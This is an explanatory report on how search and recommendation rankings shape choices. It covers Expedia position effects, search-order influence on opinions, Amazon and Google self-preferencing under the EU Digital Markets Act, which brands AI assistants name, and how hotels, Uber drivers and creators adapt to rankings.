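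Ursu tried to separate the explanations using advertisements. Expedia reserved places 5, 11, 17 and 23 for discounted offers that didn't name the hotel. An offer pushes the hotels below it down one place but leaves their order unchanged, so it shouldn't alter beliefs about which hotel is better. Shoppers still clicked less on hotels that an offer had pushed down, which Ursu took as evidence for the effort explanation. This reasoning holds only if people's beliefs depend on a hotel's rank among the hotels and not on its place on the page.

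Fong, Natan and Pantle tested the question more directly in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (2024). They had 961 people choose ten times from a list of ten products. Each product carried a visible bonus and a hidden one, and clicking on a product to reveal its hidden bonus cost one point. Participants kept both bonuses of the product they chose, and the points were worth real money.

One group knew the products were in random order, yet still clicked more at the top. Moving a product down one place deterred them as much as cutting its visible bonus by 0.3 points. So effort matters, or at least the habit of reading from the top does. Another group saw lists that mostly put the high hidden bonuses first, and had to discover this for themselves. For them, moving a product down one place had the same effect as cutting its visible bonus by 0.55 points. Fong and colleagues estimate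 that effort explained 35 percent of this group's difference in clicks between first and tenth place, and that beliefs about where the high hidden bonuses were explained the other 65 percent.

A third group saw a random order without knowing it was random, and behaved much like the people who knew. They don't seem to have started out believing that the top is best, which is surprising after years of using search engines. Perhaps the artificial task didn't remind them of a search engine.

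In a second experiment, with 3,533 people and lists of twenty products, Fong and colleagues secretly changed the order partway through. For some participants, the two worst products moved to the top. These participants adapted over several rounds, and the researchers calculate that the change reduced their surplus by 0.84 percent. A model that ignored learning would have predicted a loss of 3.3 percent.

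Customers can protect themselves in this way only if they find out what they have chosen. In the experiment, the hidden bonus appeared as soon as someone clicked. A hotel guest finds out weeks later, and someone who reads a misleading article may never find out. The split between effort and belief also varies, because people can learn to trust a ranking only if it is informative. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* found that display advertisements in a simulated online store changed people's beliefs about a product's price and quality, but that visibility explained most of the advertisements' effect.

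The experiments also make the Expedia results harder to interpret. Shoppers didn't know that their list was random, so part of the $1.92 may reflect trust in the site's recommendations instead of effort.

### Search order and voting preferences

The order in which people read search results might influence voters more than shoppers, because a shopper can check a hotel's price and photographs against what they want, while a voter looking up a politician has less to check against. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Robertson examined the effect on voters in a series of experiments that began with *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015).

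The best-known experiment took place during India's 2014 election. NDTV reported that more than 2,000 undecided voters had 15 minutes to read about the three leading candidates on "Kadoodle", a mock search engine whose results favoured one of them. According to Brookings, participants became about 12 percent more likely to favour the promoted candidate, and 99.3 percent were unaware of the manipulation. Across the experiments published in 2015, Epstein and Robertson reported shifts in voting preferences of 20 percent or more, and much larger ones in some demographic groups.

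For *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) recruited 1,137 Americans without strong opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of sexual orientation. Participants read a short summary of both sides, gave their opinion, searched for up to 15 minutes and gave their opinion again. For each topic, everyone had access to the same 30 real web pages, and only the order differed between groups. One group saw the pages sorted from most to least favourable, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw the two sides alternate.

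Epstein's measure is the percentage increase in the *number of people* who choose the favoured side, which makes the results sound larger than they would in percentage points:

| Topic | Chose the favoured side before | After | Reported shift | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 124 of 246 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 136 of 286 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
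| Sexual orientation | 135 of 252 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

A shift of 25 percent therefore means that, on balance, about one person in eight changed sides. In a group that starts evenly split, the shift also equals the winning margin afterwards, because 50–50 becomes 62.5–37.5. The shift can be very large when few people favoured a side to begin with. If support rises from 10 people in a hundred to 18, the shift is 80 percent. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, points out that Epstein has told the press that "as many as 80%" of voters in some groups can be shifted, which readers could easily take to mean four voters in five.

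These effects are still large for fifteen minutes of reading, and they have been replicated. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found a shift of 39 percent in a replication that was part of three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports a shift of 51.5 percent from changing the order of videos about two Australian politicians. Much of this work comes from Epstein's group. An independent study, *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), had Americans rate their agreement with a claim before and after using a manipulated search engine. The bias of the results predicted how far opinions moved, but only when participants had clicked through to an article. This fits the Expedia finding that the order determined what people opened, while what they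 did next depended on the page.

The main objection is that searching in a laboratory differs from searching in everyday life. Real search engines rarely sort pages from one extreme to the other. Voters also write their own queries, hear from friends and television, and have months to come across the other side. Participants in these experiments used one source in one sitting, then answered the same question a second time, which may have encouraged them to show they had learned something. Epstein and Li acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the new opinions lasted.

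They reply that a real search engine could show people biased results many times, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content enlarges the shifts. They also argue that rivals can answer a campaign advertisement with one of their own but can't answer a dominant search engine's ranking. Both points are about what a search engine could do, and the experiments provide no evidence that one has tried to swing an election.

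Even taken at face value, the figures imply a modest effect on a whole electorate. If 10 percent of voters are undecided and look up the candidates online, and they start out evenly split, a shift of 20 percent among them produces a two-percentage-point margin. That could decide a close election if all of them saw results biased in the same direction and nothing else offset the effect.

### What weakens the effect

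Epstein and Li excluded people with strong opinions because they expected them to be hard to influence. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) describes an experiment on people who already had a view on a debated topic. Everyone got the same 40 results, in orders with different degrees of bias for or against that view. Those who saw biased lists read more material that contradicted their opinion, but they interacted less with the page, and 19 percent of users abandoned the search. The researchers suspect a backfire effect, in which people who meet opposing arguments hold their own view more firmly. A biased order may put a page in front of such readers without getting them to take it seriously.

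The effect is also weaker for familiar names. A traveller who wants a particular hotel will look for it wherever it is ranked, as Compiani's two scores imply. Greminger cites research on search advertising that found larger position effects for smaller or less prominent advertisers. A high or low place therefore matters most to little-known sellers.

Shoppers can also change the site's list by sorting hotels by price or filtering out those without parking. The Expedia records leave out these searches, so the measured effects apply to people who accepted the list as it came. Most people apparently accept it. Ursu also examined records of searches for Manhattan hotels on a similar travel site. Shoppers sorted or filtered the results in only 32 percent of those searches, and in 67 percent they considered only the first page.

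## Foreclosure: options that stay available and are not seen

A traveller who looks only at the first page won't book a hotel on the second, however good or cheap it is. Consumer researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options a person notices and weighs before choosing. It is usually small, because finding and comparing options takes effort. Foreclosure here means leaving an option formally available while making it unlikely to enter anyone's consideration set. Competition lawyers use the word for shutting a rival out of a market, but a post or a job vacancy can also be foreclosed.

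Foreclosure is worse for a seller than an ordinary low ranking. A hotel ranked twentieth can win customers by cutting its price, because some shoppers will see the new price. If no shoppers see the hotel, even halving the price gains it nothing, so it is no longer competing, although its rooms are still for sale.

### How an option drops out of sight

The most familiar cause of foreclosure is a low rank. In Expedia's random lists, hotels below twentieth place still got some clicks, so a low place on the first page isn't foreclosure. Page breaks have a larger effect: in about two thirds of the Manhattan searches that Ursu examined, shoppers considered only the first page, which foreclosed every hotel on page two.

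An item may also never have been a candidate for ranking. A post outside the pool that X's system collects has no rank, so scrolling further won't turn it up. Its author will have trouble telling whether the post missed the pool or scored badly, because either way it gets few views.

Some interfaces feature only one option. When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the product page gives one of them the main purchase button, known as the Buy Box, and puts the others behind a link. Ranking second is then worth very little, even if the top two sellers' scores were almost equal.

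When does low visibility amount to absence? No percentage marks the point, but three questions help:

1. How many of the people who might want the option reach it?
2. How much effort does reaching it take?
3. Could they know that it exists?

The first question is about people who might want the option, because a book of Norwegian poetry isn't foreclosed just because most English readers never come across it. The third often matters more than the second, as with the job on page 40. Here is how some cases come out, on rough judgement:

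| Option | Who reaches it | Effort | Could they know it exists? | Foreclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel at the bottom of page one | Many shoppers | Some scrolling | Yes | No |
| Hotel at the top of page two | Perhaps one shopper in three | One click | They know there are more hotels, but not which | Partly |
| Post that missed the candidate pool | People who visit the author's profile | Looking up the author | Only if they know the author | Yes, for strangers |
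| Seller without the Buy Box | Shoppers who open the list of other sellers | One click | Yes, if they notice the link | Partly |
| Brand that an AI assistant never names | People who already know the brand | Typing its name | Not from the assistant's answer | Yes, for newcomers |

An option can be foreclosed for some people and easy to reach for others. A vacancy that a job board never recommends is still open to anyone who hears about it from a friend at the company.

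### How an early lead grows

An option can be foreclosed even when nobody dislikes it or prefers another one. A small accident can grow through a feedback loop in which reactions to an item affect its exposure, and its exposure affects later reactions. Exposure is the attention an item is expected to get from its position.

Suppose two posts are equally good, and each appeals to one in ten people who see it. By luck, post A gets three likes in its first hour and post B gets two. The system puts the post with more likes on top, where all of the next hundred visitors see it, while only 40 of them see the post below. A gains ten likes and B gains four, so A now leads 13 to 6. After another hundred visitors, the score is 23 to 10. An engineer who checks the records will correctly find that A is much more popular, but may wrongly conclude that it is better.

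Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested it in an experiment called Music Lab. They built a website where visitors could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs, and others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. The researchers randomly split this second group into several separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, to see whether the same songs became most popular in each.

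When visitors could see the counts, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2025) overstates the result when it describes the songs' success as largely independent of quality.

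Music Lab's visitors may have taken a high count as a sign that a song was good, so the experiment mixes the effect of exposure with the effect of other people's opinions. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, removed opinions altogether. They simulated a social network of 1,000 users over 60 days. The users wrote posts, opened feeds of ten posts and picked at random which ones to react to, so no post was better than any other. Each post stayed in circulation for 72 hours. The researchers then counted how many posts ever appeared in anyone's feed under different ranking rules:

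| Rule for filling the feed | Posts that appeared in at least one feed |
|---|---|
| Most reactions first | 1.8% |
| Newest first | 38.4% |
| Posts liked by users with similar likes | 99.7% |
| Mostly followed accounts, most reactions first | 74.5% |
| Mostly followed accounts, newest first | 93.2% |
| Weighted score of several signals | 97.8% |

Ranking by reactions hid more than 98% of posts, and about half of the users who posted had none of their posts shown to anyone. A post's reaction count at ten hours predicted its later exposure almost perfectly. Dislikes counted as reactions too, so a post could have gained exposure by annoying people. The users reacted at random, so the ranking rule alone determined which posts were widely shown.

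When most of the feed came from followed accounts, many posts were seen that would otherwise have gone unseen, and every user who posted was seen by someone. But when the system ranked posts from followed accounts by reactions, the extra exposure went mainly to users who already had the most connections.

Real platforms use more than raw reaction counts to rank posts. X sorts by predicted reactions and reserves a place for a little-seen post from a small account, so its feed is closer to the last row of the table than the first. However, a post counts as seen if it reaches a single user, so posts counted as seen in the last row may still have almost no audience.

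Dunivin and Smaldino think academic search engines such as Google Scholar create a similar feedback loop. Highly cited papers appear near the top of the results, where more researchers find and cite them. Dunivin and Smaldino compare this to ants, which follow the strongest scent trail and strengthen it as they walk. They accept that a shared set of well-known papers helps a field, but they want researchers to be able to reduce the weight given to popularity or have the search engine add some randomness to the scores. Randomness would bring up worse papers as well as neglected ones, so a researcher looking for the standard reference would want it switched off.

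In shops, customer reviews are the equivalent of citations. A new seller has none, and needs customers to get some. *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025), a review of the economic research, cites work by Vellodi which found that hiding the reviews of highly rated established firms can bring in more newcomers and leave consumers better off. Hiding reviews deprives shoppers of information they could use, but it can still benefit them because it draws in sellers who would otherwise stay out of the market, expecting never to be seen.

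### What ranking brings to light

Defenders of recommender systems reply that ranking also brings up niche items that nobody would otherwise have found. The simulation partly supports them. Showing the newest posts first, with no prediction, left more than 60 percent of posts unseen because new ones kept pushing them down. The systems that matched users with similar likes showed nearly every post to at least one user. Without a recommender system, a person with an obscure taste would need luck to find the one post in a thousand that suits them.

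It is less clear how far this holds outside a simulation. The method that did best was collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. Morini and colleagues warn against concluding that real versions of it are free of popularity bias. Other researchers have found that it favours popular items when it learns from real records, in which a few items already have most of the clicks. The simulation had no such records to learn from, and new posts kept replacing old ones.

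Some evidence also comes from real markets. Garcia Pires and colleagues report a 2024 study by Kaye, which found that personalised rankings on travel sites help people discover little-known hotels but also let hotels charge more. This is presumably because a hotel whose visitors already suit it has less need to compete on price, so guests may find a better match and pay extra for it.

The same system can foreclose some options and uncover others, and with a limited number of places it can hardly avoid doing both. Helping users find niche items doesn't answer the complaint of a seller whom the system ranks too low to be seen. But judging that complaint requires comparing the ranking with another workable one, because no ranking would show everyone everything.

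### When the platform is also a seller

A company that ranks products and also sells some of them has an incentive to rank its competitors' products so low that few people see them. Self-preferencing means ranking one's own products or services above comparable ones from others, and most of the dispute is about what counts as comparable.

The largest body of evidence concerns Amazon, which sells batteries, clothes and much else under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. Waldfogel collected over eight million search results from Amazon's sites in 22 countries for *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024). Amazon's own products ranked on average 24 places higher than other products with similar basic characteristics, or about half a page at roughly 50 results per page. This advantage was also large compared with those of 142 other popular brands.

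The figure may not measure favouritism alone. Shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons that aren't in the data, such as trust in a familiar name, and a ranking built only to predict sales would then put those brands higher. Waldfogel accepts that this makes the level of self-preferencing hard to measure. A sudden change in that level is easier to interpret, because shoppers' opinions of a brand rarely shift within a month.

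In October 2023, Amazon's advantage suddenly fell from about 30 places to about 20, while other major brands stayed where they were. *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2024), a revised version of the study, traces about three quarters of the fall to which products Amazon listed at all in the first three pages, or about 150 results, rather than to the order in which it listed them. The share of Amazon's available products that appeared there dropped from nearly 55 percent to roughly 45 percent, while the share for other companies' products stayed at about 57 percent. Amazon was discontinuing some of its brands at the time, but Waldfogel counted only products still on sale.

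A month earlier, the European Union had designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a law that restricts what the largest platforms may do. The US Federal Trade Commission had just sued Amazon, alleging among other things that it placed its own products above ones it knew to be better. The change appeared worldwide, including in countries where neither authority has power, so the timing can't show which of them prompted it. A fall also doesn't prove that the earlier ranking was unfair, since a company worried about regulators might rank its own products lower than they deserve. Amazon says its ranking models don't factor in whose product it is.

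Farronato, Fradkin and Mackay, in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw. They too found Amazon's brands ranked above products that looked similar in the data. Amazon's brands got 30 to 60 percent of the extra prominence that a sponsored product gets, without paying for it.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera, whose work Garcia Pires and colleagues summarise, reject this way of measuring. They argue that a product's total visibility across the site, including carousels and notifications, matters more than its place in particular searches. By that broader measure they found little evidence of self-preferencing in three countries. Both results can be right, because a brand could do unusually well in some searches while its overall visibility stays ordinary. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also surveyed consumers, who mostly said that proof of self-preferencing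 wouldn't change how they shop. Those answers are some evidence of Amazon's hold on its customers, but little evidence of whether customers are missing better products, since they can't judge products they haven't seen.

A platform can give its own products an advantage without changing the ranking formula. Garcia Pires and colleagues point out that the platform knows which product details the ranking system uses and can fill them in thoroughly for its own products. Better details move those products up the ranking, which brings early sales, and those sales feed the loop described above.

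The effect on other sellers is uncertain. Lee and Musolff found that Amazon favours itself in awarding the Buy Box, but that this doesn't much deter sellers from joining. Cai and colleagues found that when the UK's competition authority limited Amazon's discretion over the Buy Box, sellers with weaker rankings left the markets for top-rated products and moved to lower-rated niches. Counting the sellers who remain on a site would miss this move.

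### Google's flight box

A search engine can practice self-preferencing by showing its own service in a box at the top of the page instead of ranking it higher in the list. Edelman and Lai (2016), in *Design of Search Engine Services*, studied the box Google introduced for its own flight search. Google showed the box for some searches but not for similar ones, which gave them a natural experiment.

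Where Google's box appeared, clicks on paid advertisements rose by more than half, and unpaid results lost about as many clicks as the advertisements gained. People who cared most about relevance turned to the advertisements, while those drawn by a listing's position and appearance tended to click on the box.

A travel site could still reach these people, but more often it had to pay for an advertisement to do so. Partial foreclosure of the free results thus raised demand for Google's advertising. The experiment doesn't show that Google designed the box for that purpose, and some travellers probably found the box useful. The experiment is also over a decade old and covers only one kind of search.

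### The European rule and its enforcement

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, forbids a gatekeeper from favouring its own products and services over similar ones "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". A search engine crawls and indexes pages before it ranks them, so the rule also covers sites that never become candidates for ranking. The ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

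On 23 July 2026 the Commission, which enforces the Act, found that Google had broken this rule by placing its own services at the top of the page and giving them richer visuals and filters than similar services from other companies. The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), lists these services as shopping comparison, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. The Commission fined Google €460 million for this and another €430 million for restrictions on app developers in its app store. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties of up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover.

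Google introduced a new search layout in Europe on 8 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*). One specialised search engine now appears at the top of the page, two more follow with fewer details, and a carousel of hotels, airlines and restaurants appears below them without real-time prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. An unnamed Google official called the change the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's 29-year history, and the company says it helps intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. Stanciuc points out that every figure behind these claims comes from Google.

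Google has an interest in making the remedy look bad, but its point about local businesses is plausible. The new layout gives the best place to another intermediary with its own ranking. A small hotel that few people saw under Google's box may be just as hard to find on a comparison site, because a rule against self-preferencing can change who gets the top places but not how many there are.

The European Commission says it is still discussing with Google how the principles of the decision should apply to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

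### Assistants that name a few products

An AI assistant asked for a cordless drill typically names a handful of brands, and the shopper has no second page or longer list to inspect. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured which brands appear in such answers. The researchers asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise, and put each request to each model 40 times. They took most of their list of competing brands from market data instead of the models' answers, so that they could detect brands the models left out.

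The models never named many large brands, including Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, Braun and Philips for coffee makers, and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. Being well known helped a brand surprisingly little. For drills and jackets, the models tended to recommend expensive brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx, which is unhelpful for someone who didn't think to mention their tight budget. The best predictor of a brand's prominence in the models' recommendations was how often people search for it on Google, though this is only a correlation.

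DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi each appeared in all 240 drill lists. Each list had only five places, so no other brand appeared, even though language models choose their words partly at random. A shopper would not have found a sixth brand by asking again or by asking a different company's model.

Did the models not know the missing brands, or did the question fail to bring them to mind? The researchers tried more detailed requests on two of the brands, without naming either:

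| Request | Lists that included Craftsman | Lists that included L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product type only | 0% | 0% |
| A realistic shopper's needs and budget | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Wording taken from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models evidently knew both brands. In one realistic request, a teacher wanted a tough, affordable, practical jacket for school trips, which is close to what L.L.Bean sells, but such requests rarely produced its name. The models named it reliably only when the request used phrases that a shopper would be unlikely to use without having already read the company's advertising. L.L.Bean fails the third question of the test, whether people could know that the option exists, for anyone who relies on the assistant alone.

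Malthouse and colleagues turned off web search and chose the limit of five brands. An assistant with web search might name other brands, and a user can ask for twenty. But few people will ask for more if the first five look reasonable.

### Agents that shop for the user

Software agents, which act for the user, could in principle undo much of this foreclosure. People give up after the first page because looking further is tedious, but a program can read page 40 as easily as page 1, compare every seller behind the Buy Box, and apply the user's own criteria. An agent could also make foreclosure worse if, for example, it buys a drill without showing the user the alternatives. The user's consideration set is then whatever the agent looked at, and the user may never learn what that was.

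An agent needs access to the sites that offer options before it can widen someone's choices, and the sites' owners may not want to grant it. Gamba and colleagues use the example of ad blockers in Google's Chrome browser to show how a company can weaken such tools without banning them. Blockers used to inspect each request a web page made and cancel the ones that fetched advertisements. A redesign announced in 2019 instead required them to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and limited how many rules could be active. Ad blockers were still allowed, but they could do less. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, cited security and speed. Its reasons had some basis, since malicious extensions had the same broad powers, and developers still disagree about how much the blockers lost. People who want the old kind can use Firefox, which kept it, if they are willing to change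 browsers.

A shop could treat shopping agents the same way, staying open to human visitors while limiting how many pages a program may load or which prices it can read. Much may depend on the technical standards agents use to connect to other services. The main one is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024 and later donated to an industry foundation. Gamba and colleagues object that platform companies fill the foundation's governing board, while organisations representing users have no formal standing. The standard is new enough that it could still change. It is open to many agents but does not oblige a shop to admit them.

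The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) sets out binding measures that give competing AI services equal access to features of Android, Google's phone operating system. These measures help an AI assistant work on the phone but don't oblige a shop to give it access. Google is appealing and argues that the measures would weaken Android's security (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

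## Incentives: how the ranked adapt to the ranking

Sellers who lose their place in a ranking usually try to get it back. A hotel owner cuts prices, a video maker tries a new format, and a driver accepts trips she would rather refuse. Their income depends on visibility, so a ranking influences what they offer as well as what their customers choose.

### The adaptation loop

The influence runs in a loop:

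1. The platform chooses an objective and builds a ranking to serve it.
2. The people it ranks work out, or guess, what moves them up.
3. They change what they offer.
4. Everyone then chooses from a different set of options, and the system learns from their reactions.

Suppose a cookery site ranks recipes by how long readers stay on the page. A cook notices that her longer posts rank higher, and starts opening each recipe with a story about a family holiday. Other cooks lose readers unless they do the same, so most of them add stories too. A year later, someone who only wants to know how long to boil an egg has to scroll past a story on most of the site's recipes. Nobody at the company asked for the stories. Time on the page was a reasonable sign of a good recipe until cooks began trying to increase it, an example of what economists call Goodhart's law.

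The number of top places is fixed, so much of this effort cancels out. If every cook adds 500 words, the order of the recipes hardly changes, and readers are left with longer pages. If every hotel in a city cuts its price by €5, the order hardly changes either, but guests save €5. Whether the effort benefits users therefore depends largely on whether the ranking rewards something worth having for its own sake.

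Companies can easily overlook these effects. Eisfeld (2023) points out in *How Do Online Product Rankings Influence Sellers’ Pricing Behavior?* that a travel site can test a new ranking on some of its customers, but that the test won't show how hotels would respond. A hotel is unlikely to change its prices because of a short trial it knows nothing about. The ranking that wins the trial may do worse once sellers have adapted to it.

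### Hotels that cut prices to rank higher

Expedia says it considers how competitive a hotel's price is when ranking it. To measure the effect of price on rank, Eisfeld collected the site's lists daily in February and March 2019 and compared each of about 2,800 Paris hotels with itself on different dates. This removes the influence of anything constant about a hotel, such as its building. But hotels charge more when demand is high, and high demand might also move a hotel up the list. Eisfeld therefore used price changes that could be predicted from other prices, such as those of neighbouring hotels or nearby Airbnb flats.

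A hotel that charged one dollar more ranked about three places lower. With 55 hotels on a page, an $18 increase would move it down a whole page.

A hotel that raises its price therefore loses customers in two ways. Suppose 1,000 people see a hotel at €100 a night and 50 of them book, bringing in €5,000. At €110, 46 of the 1,000 would book, and revenue would rise to €5,060. But if the higher price also moves the hotel down the list, so that only 800 people see it, it gets about 37 bookings and €4,050. The hotel therefore keeps its price at €100, although it would have raised it if its rank didn't depend on price.

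In Eisfeld's simulations, Expedia's ranking made prices €1.89 lower on average than a random order would, a small saving on a typical Paris price of €135. Guests gained and hotels lost profit. The result is tentative because it relies on an older estimate of how much effort shoppers will make, and one sentence in the paper's introduction gives the opposite direction for the effect on prices. Evidence from eBay supports the result. Eisfeld reports that Dinerstein and colleagues found sellers there cut their prices after a redesign made the cheapest offers easier to find.

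Expedia's commission gives it a reason to show guests good offers, but it can also work against guests' interests. Eisfeld cites research by Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, who found that hotels charging less on their own websites ranked lower on travel sites. Germany's competition authority had banned contract clauses that promised travel sites the best price, but a ranking can put similar pressure on hotels without a clause. The travel site needn't intend this, because a system that predicts bookings will learn that people often look at such hotels and then book elsewhere.

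### How Uber steered its drivers

Uber's app shows drivers one ride request at a time, like a ranking with only one visible place. Rosenblat and Stark studied how the company used the app to steer drivers in 2014 and 2015.

A driver had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without seeing the destination or the fare. One driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained that he might drive 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. There was a good reason to hide the destination, since drivers who couldn't see it found it harder to refuse people going to neighbourhoods they disliked. But hiding it also led drivers to accept trips that weren't worth their time.

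In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 "safe rides fee", then a commission of at least 20 percent on the remaining $4. That left the driver with at most $3.20 before petrol and other costs, or $9.60 an hour if reaching the passenger and completing the trip took 20 minutes.

Uber also offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly income, for example $22, and made up the difference if their fares came to less. To qualify, a driver typically had to opt in, accept 90 percent of requests, complete one trip an hour, be online for at least 50 minutes of every hour and keep a high rating. Some guarantees also required trips to start in a particular area. Uber did not disclose how it chose drivers to invite.

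The guarantee made turning down a bad trip expensive. Suppose a driver works five hours, earns $15 an hour in fares and expects a top-up of $7 an hour, or $35 in all. If she gets 20 requests, she can refuse two and keep the top-up. Refusing a third lowers her acceptance rate to 85 percent and costs her the $35, so she is better off taking the $3.20 trip. She was free to ignore the offer, but once she opted in, working that evening was much like working a shift.

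Some of the pressure on Uber drivers was coercive, because the company could close their accounts if they cancelled too often or their rating fell below about 4.6 stars out of 5. Drivers responded by handing out bottled water, lending phone chargers and trying to guess whether a passenger wanted to talk. Some put up signs explaining that four stars was a failing grade.

Other incentives worked less well. Uber's map showed "surge" areas, where high demand had temporarily raised fares. Drivers heading for an area at 3.5 times the usual fare might get a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times, because the multiplier depended on the passenger's location. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared. "Don't chase the surge" became standard advice to new drivers.

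Rosenblat and Stark drew on about 1,350 items from five online forums and interviews with seven drivers. They acknowledge that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions, or more problems, than other drivers. The study is good evidence of what the rules were and how drivers could react to them, but it can't show how common each reaction was. In a survey that Uber commissioned, 85 percent of drivers gave flexibility as a major reason for driving.

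### Pay that drivers can't predict

Uber has since changed how it pays drivers. *FairFare* (2025), a study of American drivers' pay records, reports that in many US markets an algorithm began setting pay trip by trip in early 2022, replacing fixed rates per mile and minute. In Britain, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 percent, until it introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately.

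*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the results of the change using more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, who had obtained their records under data protection law. Average hourly pay, including time waiting for requests, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25 percent, as the company says, but the median rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half.

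The drivers were volunteers recruited through a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The study also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes at the time, such as an increase in the number of drivers.

Binns and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from its length, time of day and other details. Models trained on 2022 trips were useless for predicting 2023 pay. Drivers' experience of which trips paid well had probably lost much of its value too, making it harder for them to work out what Uber rewarded. But a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber keeps it unchanged for long enough.

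Uber drivers are left to guess why they aren't getting requests. One wondered, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" Binns and colleagues don't establish whether Uber penalises refusals by sending fewer requests, but drivers who suspect a penalty accept the next trip "whether it suits me or not".

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, deals with both the control and the guessing. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Under the directive's preamble, control can take the form of penalties or "pressure" as well as direct instructions. That description fits the combination of guarantees, ratings and acceptance rates fairly well.

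Platforms must also tell workers which main factors their automated systems consider, how much each one matters and how the worker's behaviour affects the result. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision, and only a human may suspend or restrict an account. These rules cover self-employed people too. The preamble counts limiting someone's access to work assignments as a restriction. Read broadly, this would mean that software can't stop offering work on its own to a driver who refuses too many trips. But dispatch software decides who gets each trip, and it isn't clear when sending someone fewer trips becomes a restriction.

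The directive does not cover sites that advertise or display service providers without organising their work. It does not help hotels, or plumbers whose income depends on their place in a directory.

Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Meanwhile, courts and regulators have been applying other laws. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

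### What creators choose to make

People who make videos or write posts can change their product more easily than a hotel can, so a ranking may affect them more. Suppose four video makers compete for 900 viewers, of whom 600 like football and 300 like chess. If the site shows each viewer videos on their favourite subject, and makers who cover the same subject split its viewers equally, three will make football videos and get 200 viewers each, and the fourth will make chess videos and get 300. Nobody gains by switching, since a maker who moved to the other subject would get only 150.

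Now suppose the site gives everyone the same list, with the most-clicked subject on top, and few people look further down. The chess maker loses her audience and switches to football. All four makers now share 600 viewers, and the chess fans have no chess to watch.

Computer scientists have studied more general versions of this problem. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt showed that whether creators specialise depends on how much audience tastes differ and how much it costs to make something that appeals to several tastes at once. Such models assume that creators know what the system rewards, but few do.

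Creators' gains also depend on which reactions the ranking counts. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a news ranking in which readers could click on an article and then highlight it. In the version with the largest reward for highlighting, a click earned an article one point and a click followed by a highlight earned 101. An article with 100 clicks would have 100 points if nobody highlighted it and 600 if five of those readers did.

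The researchers expected readers with extreme views to highlight the most, and their participants' data fitted this. When the ranking was personalised and gave a large reward for highlights, the articles those readers chose rose up the lists, and other people clicked on them more. The set of articles was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that writers would change what they write. But it does show that they would gain by appealing to keen partisans, since an article that five of them highlight would rank above one that a hundred people only read.

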